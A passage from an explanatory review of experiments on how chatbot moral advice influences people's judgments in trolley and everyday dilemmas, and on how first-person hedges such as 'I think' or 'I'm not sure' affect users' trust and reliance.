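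The researchers thought people might follow a chatbot's moral advice because they see it as an authority or because they find its arguments plausible, so they had participants rate authority and plausibility. These ratings are hard to interpret as causes of a judgment, because someone who has just followed advice has a motive to call it plausible. The researchers themselves think people may rationalise their judgments after the fact.

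Advice without an argument resembles a flat moral assertion such as "it's wrong to tell your uncle that". The follow-up did not compare wordings of the verdict, so it can't show whether "I think it's wrong" would have influenced fewer people than "it's wrong". But it gives developers a reason not to assume that users will discount a verdict because it lacks an argument.

The footbridge dilemma is also unusual because the main arguments on both sides are obvious from the scenario. Readers know that pushing someone could save five people, and they can imagine what the push involves, so they're aware of these arguments even when the advice omits them. Reasons may matter more when people hadn't already considered them. Landes and colleagues later tested good, absent and absurd reasons on everyday dilemmas.

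### Which verdict moved people

Both experiments compared people who had read opposite advice, and neither included a group that read none. A 43-point gap in approval could therefore mean that advice to push the man raised approval, that advice against pushing lowered it, or both. This matters because only the advice against pushing resembles an assistant saying "that's wrong". Most people disapprove of pushing anyway, so the 27% who approved after reading advice against it might be close to the share who would have approved with no advice.

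Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added the missing no-advice group in a Japanese study. Of the 111 people in that group, 22.5% approved of pushing the man and 50.5% approved of pulling the switch. Another 1,814 people each made one of four decisions after reading advice from GPT-4, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice changed judgments about pulling the switch but had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing the man.

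The group without advice is an imperfect baseline because it answered a separate survey that included other questions. But Ikeda's test also included the groups that read opposite advice, and it showed no detectable difference among them on the footbridge dilemma. Ikeda therefore failed to reproduce the effect that Krügel and colleagues relied on in their follow-up. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not shift judgments that come from strong negative feelings, and that Japanese participants may have been particularly resistant. Participants who had forgotten the advice may also have diluted any effect, since Ikeda doesn't report excluding them.

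Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026) studied 1,168 people, mostly students in Germany, and also included a group without advice. The others read short, cautiously worded advice with an explanation, supposedly from an AI or a human expert. Advice to follow a moral rule, the kind closest to "that's wrong", raised the odds of choosing the rule-based option by about 75%, whichever source was named. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect. This is the reverse of what the footbridge figures might suggest, but Wolff's dilemmas did not include the footbridge, and some weren't really moral, such as a choice between a train and a bus.

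The effect was also much smaller. Wolff's participants followed the advice about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. In the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues, participants followed ChatGPT's advice about 72% of the time when it came with an argument and 77% when it didn't. It would be unwise to take the footbridge numbers as typical of moral advice.

The advice itself is also out of date. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) gave two later models the footbridge dilemma 1,000 times each and asked for a yes or no. GPT-4o never answered yes and answered no 89% of the time. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes in 40% of cases and refused to answer in 33%. Both models are now old, and a user today might get a different answer.

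### Relief from a hard choice

Krügel and colleagues reach their explanation by elimination. If people follow advice whether or not it comes with an argument, and whether it comes from a chatbot or a moral advisor, perhaps their situation is what matters. Someone torn between two terrible options can take whichever one the advisor names, stop deliberating, and leave any justification for later. *Justification optional* cautiously suggests that taking advice may be an easy way out of the dilemma.

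This differs from deference because a person who wants relief adopts the view because it ends the deliberation, not because the adviser holds it, and might have accepted the opposite view just as readily. The footbridge results are compatible with either explanation. Participants knew nothing about the "moral advisor" except the title, and they may have deferred to both sources.

An experimenter could separate deference from relief by telling people that a coin toss had picked the recommendation. People would then have no one's judgment to defer to, but they might still follow the advice for relief from the dilemma. Another test would let people decline to judge, so that those who wanted to escape the dilemma could do so without following anyone. If advice works by offering relief, it should also have more influence in harder dilemmas and leave people feeling less burdened.

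Wolff's results give little support to these last two predictions. People followed advice about equally often in easy and hard dilemmas. Receiving advice did not make them more certain, and it detectably reduced their sense of responsibility only in the easy dilemmas, where they had the least reason to escape it. Wolff reports in the results section that advice made the hard dilemmas feel less easy, but in the abstract and discussion that it made them feel easier. Either way, the effect was only barely significant.

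Ikeda's study provides some support for the relief account. People who find decisions difficult and worry about getting them wrong were more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer, whereas trust in AI made no detectable difference. But this measure depends on people knowing what they would have said without advice, and participants in the first trolley experiment were bad at judging that.

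Relief should also matter less to people who have already made up their minds. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then judged a war dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the cadets had answered, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answer, in nearly identical proportions for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. These cadets had already made the hard choice unaided, so a wish to escape it doesn't obviously explain the changes. They may have deferred to a familiar teammate or been persuaded by the consideration the adviser raised. Some might also have changed their answer just because they were asked again, which can't be ruled out because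 no group was asked again without advice.

If relief does explain part of the effect, teaching users to ask a chatbot for alternative arguments may not be enough. Krügel and colleagues recommended this in 2023, and Ostermaier gave similar advice in an interview with the University of Southern Denmark the same year. Asking for other arguments could help people who have heard only one side, but it would do less for people who mainly want the question settled. *Justification optional* therefore suggests that users may need ethical literacy as well as digital literacy.

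Relief would also affect how the three wordings compare. "It's wrong" and "I think it's wrong" both give a torn user an answer, so the difference between them might matter little. "My guidelines don't allow that" leaves the moral question open, so the user would still have to decide. But the laptop seller may not be torn. Someone who has already decided to lie for an extra $100 has no dilemma to resolve and may not welcome a verdict they didn't ask for.

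## Deferring to a chatbot on everyday dilemmas

The trolley experiments suggest that a chatbot's verdict can sway people with or without an argument, but users are more likely to ask about promises, favours and money than about trolley problems. Landes and colleagues therefore tested advice on small conflicts between self-interest and obligations to others. They wanted to know whether people who follow such advice see the reasons for it or just take the chatbot's word.

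Their dilemmas come from a scale of 40 short stories, each with an altruistic and an egoistic option. Singer, Kreuzpointner and colleagues developed the scale with 200 volunteers, mostly students, in *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations* (2019). In one story, someone selling an old car knows that the radiator urgently needs replacing, and a buyer who hasn't noticed offers a good price in cash. The laptop advice covers only whether to keep the promise or sell online for more, and doesn't mention inventing an excuse.

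### Human and AI advisers

In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas. Each came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or the philosopher Frederick Shields. Some participants read only altruistic advice, which in the laptop case praised trust and integrity. Others read only egoistic advice, which assured the seller that the uncle would "likely understand". Everyone then answered on the slider from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic). People who had read egoistic advice answered lower than those who had read altruistic advice, by about 13 points with one adviser and 15 with the other.

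Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive, but the study was too small to show this. The estimates differ by only 2 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

A larger study by Wolff supports this conclusion. It used 20 dilemmas from the same scale and had 754 participants. In stories about friends and relatives, participants followed AI advice 59% of the time and human advice 57%. In stories about strangers, the figures were 56% and 58%. A rate of 50% would mean the advice had no influence. In the stories about strangers, however, participants followed altruistic advice more often when it came from a human. Wolff presented the advice as the majority view of people who had answered earlier, so some participants may have been following the majority more than the adviser.

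In the study by Landes and colleagues, people rated Shields's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), even though the passages were identical.

### An adviser with a bad record

The second study created a sharper contrast, since a philosopher and a well-known chatbot may both seem respectable. Landes and colleagues told 490 people they were helping test an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants first answered the laptop or the used-car dilemma and some others. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on one of the other dilemmas.

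AdviceAI gave useful answers to about half of the participants. For the rest, the researchers had instructed it to give advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then saw the laptop or used-car dilemma again, this time with one of the passages from the first study, and answered a second time.

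After asking two questions of their own, participants with the good version rated its advice at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50, and those with the bad version rated it at −33. Yet egoistic advice then moved answers by about 18 points in both groups. Altruistic advice moved them by about 6 points when AdviceAI had a good record and 11 points when it had a bad one, a difference that could easily be chance. This null result is firmer than the first study's. Allowing for the margin of error, a record of absurd answers could have reduced AdviceAI's influence by roughly a fifth at most.

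Participants had some excuse for overlooking the bad record. They knew that the system was experimental, so they may have learned little from one poor answer about how well it would answer the next question. Recommending potted plants also showed poor judgment but not bad morals, so people might have been warier if AdviceAI had earlier recommended something cruel.

Advice on everyday dilemmas in general probably has less influence than these results suggest. Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas partly because they had shown an effect before. In the first study, ChatGPT's advice made a detectable difference in only three of the six dilemmas, most clearly in the laptop dilemma.

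### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The second study didn't show why the advice worked. The advice included reasons, and even a foolish adviser can give good ones. Participants may have ignored AdviceAI's record because they were judging the reasons for themselves.

To test this, Landes and colleagues recruited another 663 people and gave all of them the good version of AdviceAI. They then showed each person egoistic advice in one of three forms. The table describes the laptop versions.

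| Reasons given | How the advice opens | What follows | Average change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Selling for $300 "allows you to capitalize on a fair market opportunity" | Uses for the extra $100, and the claim that the uncle will understand | About 10 points towards the advice |
| None | "I recommend" selling the laptop for more money | A restatement of the dilemma, which makes the text as long as the others | About 7 points towards the advice |
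| Absurd | Selling for $300 is "definitely the best option" | Laptops with feelings, watching aliens and fortune-telling squirrels | About 7 points away from the advice |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons clearly did worse than none.

None of these shifts is large. Whether the advice came with good reasons or none, the average answer afterwards was still 17 points on the altruistic side. A shift of 7 to 10 points covers about a tenth of the distance from participants' average starting point to the egoistic end of the slider. By comparison, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research in which people took on about 20% to 30% of other people's advice, although those tasks may not be comparable with a moral slider. The effect also varied between studies. The egoistic passages with good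 reasons moved people about 18 points in the second study, nearly twice as far as in the third.

### The "seems good enough" account

Landes and colleagues explain the results of the three studies by a rule of thumb they call "seems good enough". They propose that people check the advice for signs that something has gone wrong and, if they find none, shift towards what it recommends, without working through the argument or looking closely at who is giving it. Someone who asks a chatbot for computer code may similarly check it for obvious faults without reading it closely enough to know that it will work.

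This would explain why Shields's doctorate added nothing and why AdviceAI's earlier nonsense did no harm, while nonsense in the advice itself did. It doesn't explain why absurd reasons reversed the effect, since readers who reject advice could just keep their original answer. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted the reversal and recommend caution about it. Readers may have inferred from the squirrel argument that there was no good argument for selling online. Or they may have thought the passage was mocking anyone who would break the promise.

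It is also debatable whether the pattern amounts to deference. Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of it and found only one. A bare recommendation persuaded people about as much as one with reasons, as would be expected if they were deferring. But advice didn't persuade people more when they thought well of the adviser, which counts against deference if deferring means adopting a view because the adviser holds it. Participants in the second study accepted a suggestion from a system that had just recommended interpretive dance, whereas Sliwa's engaged couple turn to a friend whose judgment they trust.

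Landes and colleagues answer that people can defer based on how the advice looks, without first deciding that the adviser is reliable. This is a reasonable extension of the word, but it makes deference hard to distinguish from a general readiness to accept any plausible suggestion, including one from a coin toss. The distinction matters in practice because telling users about a chatbot's past mistakes should make them more careful if they defer to its reputation, but will do little if they accept whatever looks passable. In the second case, a fluent wrong answer is more dangerous than a silly one.

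### Reasons that readers already had

The argument that users defer to the chatbot depends on the condition in which it gave advice without reasons. But as with the footbridge dilemma, readers may have supplied the reasons themselves. The main reason, an extra $100, is in the story, and even the advice without reasons repeats both prices.

Landes and colleagues could reasonably reply that participants had already answered the dilemma once, so they had presumably taken the $100 into account, and the only new information was that AdviceAI favoured selling. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because people don't always weigh every consideration properly the first time, and a recommendation can draw their attention to one side.

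The restatement that fills out the advice may also have had an effect. Landes and colleagues call it neutral, but it describes the uncle as "a family member" who has proposed "a financial transaction". That is a cold way to describe a promise to a relative, and it might make breaking the promise feel less like a betrayal. No group read the restatement without a recommendation, or answered twice with no advice, so it is unclear how much of the 7-point shift came from the recommendation.

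Adding such a group would be easy, but a stronger test would use a dilemma whose decisive reason isn't in the story. For example, the adviser might know that the uncle has already given away his old computer because he is expecting this one, while the reader doesn't. Some readers would see only "keep your promise", and others would see it with that fact. If the advice shifted both groups' judgments equally, it would be much harder to argue that readers were relying on reasons they already had.

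### How much the null result shows

Good reasons may still affect users' answers, even though the difference between giving good reasons and giving none was not significant. Landes and colleagues planned the third study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in final answers. That is about 9 points on this slider, more than the whole effect of the advice without reasons.

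The study was more precise than this suggests, because it measured how far each person moved. The published results still imply that good reasons added about 3 points, with a margin of error from 1 point less to 7 points more. Reasons may therefore have added nothing or doubled the effect of a bare recommendation.

Older persuasion research gives some idea of what to expect. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes a review of 18 experiments in which messages that spelled out their supporting arguments more fully were more persuasive. The average advantage was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14, which would be roughly 10 points on this slider. An advantage that large looks unlikely here.

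But the effects of wording are often smaller. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to address the other side's arguments. The typical effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or some 7 points on the slider, which is roughly the largest effect consistent with the third study's results. O'Keefe and Hoeken also found that the option that works better on average doesn't reliably work better in the next study. So finding no effect in two dilemmas is weak evidence that there would be none in a third.

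The third study and the trolley follow-up make it unlikely that reasons account for most of a chatbot's influence in cases like these, where the main considerations are already clear to the user. The experiments don't rule out a modest benefit from reasons, and perhaps a larger one when a user has overlooked something important.

### A difference in voice

The laptop passages differ in more than their reasons. The version without reasons begins "I recommend", so it has a speaker and an explicit recommendation. The version with good reasons is impersonal and lists the attractions of selling for $300 without stating a recommendation. The absurd version is also impersonal, but it is explicit and sounds certain.

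This could have hidden a real effect of reasons. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* also describes 17 experiments in which messages that stated their conclusion were slightly more persuasive than messages that left it implicit (a correlation of about 0.10). If the plain recommendation helped one version roughly as much as good reasons helped the other, the two versions would have had about the same effect.

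The word "I" might have made the advice more persuasive by suggesting that somebody stands behind it, or less persuasive by reminding people that it came from a chatbot. The third study therefore can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of first-person wording. An experimenter could separate them by showing people "I recommend selling it online" or "Selling it online is the best option", each with and without the same reasons.

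For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about flat moral assertion or first-person framing. "I recommend" proposes an action without calling anything right or wrong, and it isn't a hedge, as "I think" often is. The third study also tested only egoistic advice, whereas an assistant that objects to a lie takes the altruistic side. In the second study, altruistic advice moved people less than egoistic advice did, perhaps because they already leaned toward altruism and had less room to move. Wolff, who asked people to choose between two options instead of a position on a slider, found that they followed altruistic advice more often than egoistic advice. How far a bare "it's wrong" would move the laptop seller is still unknown.

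### Why trust ratings don't measure influence

Ratings of the adviser were a poor guide to its influence in the first two studies, most clearly in the second. In that study, AdviceAI's record accounted for about 22% of the variation in how trustworthy people found it, a large effect by the standards of this research, and a similar share of the variation in how willing they said they were to follow its advice. People who had seen the bad version said they were less willing to follow AdviceAI, but its advice had just moved their answers about as far as the other group's, with no detectable difference between the two.

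Participants in the second study rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy when it gave egoistic advice, yet this advice influenced them more. Many of them probably disapproved of the advice and were swayed by it anyway. In the third study, by contrast, the advice with absurd reasons got the lowest ratings and also had the least influence.

People tend to rate an adviser highly when they agree with it. In the first study, participants rated the quality of altruistic advice 79 out of 100 and egoistic advice 39, while the difference between their ratings of Shields and ChatGPT was negligible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, warns that people may greatly trust a system that aligns with them without properly assessing its advice. If users gave "it's wrong" a lower trust rating than a gentler reply, they might be objecting to the wording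 or to the verdict. To find out which, an experimenter would have to keep the verdict the same and ask what users thought before they read the reply.

People's own accounts weren't a reliable guide to how the advice had affected them either. Participants in the third study said good reasons had made them rethink their answer more than advice without reasons did, but their answers hadn't moved detectably further. All three groups were about equally likely to say they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice, including the group that had moved in the opposite direction from the other two.

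The gap between trust and influence extends beyond British participants. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which Everett co-wrote, covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice. The gap also extends beyond moral questions. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they distrusted AI for its invented facts and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily, partly because asking it was socially easier than asking a human expert. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that a person's propensity to trust doesn't predict how far they rely on AI.

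A study that measures only ratings can therefore show which wording users like or believe to be reliable, but it can't reliably show which wording changes their minds. This matters most when ratings are low. A developer might find that users are sceptical of an assistant's moral remarks and conclude that the remarks are harmless, even though users' judgments are still shifting. A developer could also make the reverse mistake and assume that users have come to depend on the assistant because its wording raised their trust.

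Reasons may still affect which assistant people turn to. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers responding to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option a participant's values favoured but justified it by appealing to the opposing value. Another appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its reasons and its recommendation. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. It received 40% of the choices, about 10 points more than the adviser that matched only their decision and 8 more than the one that matched on both.

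This is compatible with the findings of Landes and colleagues, who measured how far advice moved people rather than whom they would ask for it. Together, the findings suggest that an assistant that gave bare verdicts might sway users as much as one that gave reasons, but still lose some of them to a rival. However, Park and colleagues inferred which decision each participant favoured from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have agreed with the option classed as going against their views. The preference also weakened when people imagined giving the AI advisers new tasks. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when the task was a consultation, but in 38% when the adviser would act on the user's behalf.

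Even the slider records only what people say should be done in a story, a few moments after they read the advice. Records of real conversations don't fill the gap because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but not most of their private beliefs or later decisions.

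## "I think" and "I'm not sure": first-person wording

Landes and colleagues varied the voice of their laptop advice only by accident. No known experiment keeps an AI's moral verdict the same and changes only "that is wrong" to "I think that is wrong". *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* is the closest test on a moral question, but it removed the argument and didn't compare voices. The evidence on first-person wording therefore comes from medical questions, career advice and barbecue grills, and applying it to the lie about the laptop requires further argument.

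In a sentence like "I think it's wrong", the word "I" can mark the claim as one speaker's view and can also suggest that the speaker is a person. When a friend says it, only the first effect matters, because nobody doubts that the friend is a person. In a chatbot's reply, "I" might have both effects, and they may not influence users in the same direction.

### Doubt on medical questions

The best-known experiment on chatbots expressing doubt dates from September 2023, which is old for this field. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the US eight medical questions, each with a correct yes-or-no answer that most people couldn't recall from memory or find with a single search. One group worked without an AI. Everyone else also saw answers from a fictional "AI System A", which were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers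 were wrong.

Some participants saw only answers that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For others, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not certain, but it seems to me", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the internet before giving their own answer.

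| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with no hedging, first-person hedges made people agree with the system less, trust its answers less and get more questions right, all by statistically significant amounts. With impersonal hedges, all three differences were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

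People who never saw the AI gave the same answer as it 58% of the time, so the unhedged system added about 22 points of agreement. First-person hedges removed about 6 of those points, roughly a quarter of the system's influence. This is a fairly large effect for a few words in half of the answers.

The gain in accuracy came from the questions that the AI got wrong. On these, people answered correctly 33% of the time when the AI didn't hedge and 52% of the time when it hedged in the first person. People with no AI did better than both groups, at 65%.

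This benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. In a comparison of individual answers, a first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by about 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, adding hedges at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. This threshold is rough, and a comparison of whole groups showed no loss of accuracy on the questions the AI got right. But when a system is wrong half the time, making people wary of it can easily improve their accuracy.

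The groups rated the system's reliability and good intentions almost equally, although it influenced them to different degrees. But first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system, which one participant called "very non-committal". A developer who wants users to be careful and to come back may find that these hedges help only with the first aim.

### Doubt about an answer or about the system

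Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person doubt has a stronger effect than impersonal doubt, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that expressing doubt has any effect. When they compared the two directly, the only detectable difference was in how much people wanted to use the system.

Agreement with hedged answers was, if anything, slightly lower when the hedge was impersonal than when it was in the first person. The impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first-person group agreed less overall because its members were warier of unhedged answers.

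"I'm not sure" may make users doubt the assistant, whereas "it's not clear" may make them doubt the answer. Participants' explanations fit this idea. Asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed its limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. The confidence ratings fit less well, since first-person hedges also lowered confidence in the hedged answer slightly more than impersonal ones did.

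If this is right, an assistant that tells the laptop seller "I'm not sure, but that seems wrong" may lead him to give less weight to its later moral remarks, including ones it has good grounds to make firmly. "It's not clear that this is fair to him" would express doubt about the moral question rather than the assistant's judgment.

### Hedges between people

Between people, "I" seems to make a hedge more persuasive. Oba and Berger (2022), in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, asked 111 people to choose between two travel articles. One was longer, which meant more work for the same pay, but it came with praise from a supposed earlier participant. When the praise was "This will be a great article", 68% chose the longer one. This fell to 44% with "Looks like this will be a great article" and 63% with "Looks to me like". The difference between the two hedges could be chance in a study of this size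 (p = 0.10), but larger experiments found the same pattern. In one, 400 people read a recommendation for a product they might buy and rated the product's appeal at 4.86 out of 7 after a personal hedge, such as "I'd argue", and 4.38 after an impersonal one, such as "Arguably".

Oba and Berger think the pronoun makes speakers seem more confident because it shows they are willing to attach themselves to the claim. Readers rated speakers who used personal hedges as more confident, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in persuasion. This evidence isn't conclusive, because participants in the product experiment rated the product before judging the speaker's confidence. Someone who liked the sound of a blender might have thought better of the person recommending it.

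None of these experiments tests "I think" on its own. The nearest phrase is "I believe", which Oba and Berger tested in another version of the article choice. After "I believe this will be a great article", 63% chose the longer article, the same share as after the unhedged praise. After "I guess", only 20% did. With only about 37 people in each group, the study could have missed a reduction of about 20 points from "I believe". Still, for a human speaker, "I think" probably persuades better than an impersonal hedge of similar strength, and it may persuade nearly as well as no hedge at all.

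This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where only the first-person hedge clearly reduced agreement. But a person who says "I'd argue this is excellent" is endorsing a claim, while "I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's own doubt. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that the first person strengthens a message whether it expresses confidence or doubt. They therefore warn against first-person expressions of confidence, which could make users rely on an AI more than they should.

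Some of the apparent effect of "I" may also come from the word "guess". In the medical experiment, the first-person hedges sometimes continued with "I would guess" or "I'd guess that", while the impersonal ones always continued with "it seems like". "I guess" did very badly in the article experiment.

On this reading, "I think it's wrong" and "I'm not sure, but it seems wrong" should be treated separately, even though both are first-person hedges. The medical experiment is a better guide to the second, and the studies of people are a better guide to the first. An assistant that adds "I think" out of modesty may then influence the laptop seller about as much as one that says "it's wrong". That would be awkward if van Elswyk is right that hedging reduces the speaker's responsibility, because the assistant would take less responsibility without having less influence. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can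 Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, which discusses the published version of the research, presents much the same combination as an advantage, since a speaker can persuade people and avoid a backlash if things go badly. It is less obvious that this is good for the listener.

It is unclear how much of this advantage a chatbot would get. In an experiment with 456 people, Oba and Berger had an imaginary waiter recommend a dish with either "I feel like this is an excellent choice" or "It feels like". The personal version raised ratings by 0.84 points when the waiter was experienced and by 0.33 when the waiter was new to the job. According to Knowledge at Wharton, personal hedges also helped less when the speaker was a brand. A chatbot talks like a person but belongs to a company. People in the study by Landes and colleagues also rated ChatGPT's moral advice as less reliable than a philosopher's.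 A user who thinks of the assistant as a brand, or as a beginner in moral matters, may hear little difference between "I think it's wrong" and "it's probably wrong". The Wharton article suggests that companies can avoid the brand problem by using humanlike agents, and a chatbot could clearly serve as one.

### Does "I" make a chatbot seem human?

People in Oba and Berger's studies had no reason to think the speakers weren't human, so the results concern "I" as a mark of someone's view. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 US adults put 20 fixed questions to a simulated chatbot about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Its replies were identical except that they opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". "Found" introduces information, so "I" doesn't turn the answer into an opinion here. If the pronoun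 has an effect, it's probably because it suggests a person.

The pronoun had no detectable effect on how humanlike the system seemed or how trustworthy it seemed overall. Averaged over the five topics, it didn't change how accurate people thought the answers were or whether they would check them elsewhere. Adding a synthetic voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, although the difference in humanlikeness was less than a point on a 25-point scale.

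"I" mattered for two of the five topics. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Nobody has explained this pattern, so it is a poor basis for predicting how "I" would affect moral answers. Users might react to them as they did to the career answers, since career questions are perhaps closer to personal advice than medication questions are.

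Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two wordings on 1,530 adults from four generations. Generation Z trusted the system less and found it less human than older people did. Again, "I" had no overall effect, and no generation responded to it differently. The design matches the 2024 study closely enough that the two may share participants, so the later result shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.

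One pronoun may be too small a cue, particularly for people who have spent years using chatbots that say "I". *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a larger change to both a chatbot's design and how sociably it conversed. Many groups of users found the more humanlike version more human, but their ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness were not detectably higher. In Egypt, India and Japan, even the rating for "humanlike" didn't change detectably.

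These results partly answer Ayad and Mitra's concern that the first person leads users to mistake a program for something that can judge. The word "I" probably doesn't do that by itself. But "Here's what I found" implies only that the chatbot looked something up, while "I think" uses a verb of thinking. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that came closer to testing this. It compared "I think" with "ShapeBot thinks", and "thinks" with "knows", in recommendations from an AI called ShapeBot. Both the switch from "I" to the name and the choice of verb affected how much people relied on the AI.

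There is also some evidence that users may trust a chatbot less when it claims to have a mental life. In a US sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found lower emotional trust and lower trust in the chatbot's competence when replies contained "reasoning self-attributions", which seems to mean statements in which a chatbot credits itself with reasoning. Users probably wouldn't hear a casual "I think" that way, but "I've thought hard about this, and I think you'd be wrong to lie to him" might qualify. Developers who worry that "I think" sounds too human can't assume that "As an AI, I think" would be received any better, because disclaimers about being an AI also lowered trust in the chatbot's competence.

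### What more recent work adds

Later research gives reason for caution about the hopeful idea from the medical experiment that showing doubt makes people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer similar medical questions with help from a language model. The researchers displayed numerical uncertainty scores instead of verbal hedges, either for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for individual words. A comparison group saw no scores.

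None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Scores for individual words, shown as darker or lighter highlighting, made people agree with the model more often. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers without increasing agreement. With scores for each step, people also checked fewer links and did fewer searches, perhaps because they felt that the model had already done the checking.

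This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because a verbal hedge is much simpler than a diagram full of percentages. But it shows that users can rely on honest-looking detail about uncertainty instead of checking for themselves. An assistant might give similar detail on a moral question by grading each reason, telling the laptop seller that the promise weighs heavily, the uncle's feelings probably matter too, and the $100 counts for less. Villavicencio and colleagues' results suggest that the seller could accept this assessment without weighing the reasons independently.

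A hedge is also useful only if it reflects the model's confidence. Kim and colleagues placed theirs at random, which suited an experiment but would be a poor policy for a product. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied whether models do better when they choose their own hedges. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 collections and told them to hedge when uncertain. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and calculating the share of new answers compatible with that sentence, so eight out of ten meant a confidence of 0.8. They then averaged these scores over all of a model's sentences containing "I think" to find the level of confidence the phrase stood for in its answers.

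Within one collection of questions, this level was fairly stable. For GPT-5, the average for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within about 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one collection to another, the typical error rose to 0.26. "I think" could therefore stand for quite different levels of confidence in answers about different subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 within a collection and 0.12 across collections, but its various hedges stood for nearly the same level of confidence, so a reader would have learned little from its choice of hedge.

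Models were somewhat better at ranking their hedges from more to less confident, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model (1 means identical rankings). So users can learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedged at all, but not much from its choice of "I think" over "probably".

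Their method could be useful for moral answers because it measures whether a model gives the same answer each time, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. A developer could ask for a verdict on the same quarrel 20 times, in slightly different words, and let the model say "it's wrong" without hedging only if nearly all the verdicts agreed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's findings suggest that for many everyday quarrels, the verdicts would disagree too often.

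### From checkable answers to moral ones

Kim and colleagues could treat lower reliance as an improvement because their questions had right answers. People relied too much if they agreed with a wrong answer, and too little if they disagreed with a right one. But if a hedge made fewer people accept an assistant's verdict that the seller should keep the promise and forgo the extra $100, we couldn't tell from the data whether it had helped them resist a machine's opinion or led them to reject a good one.

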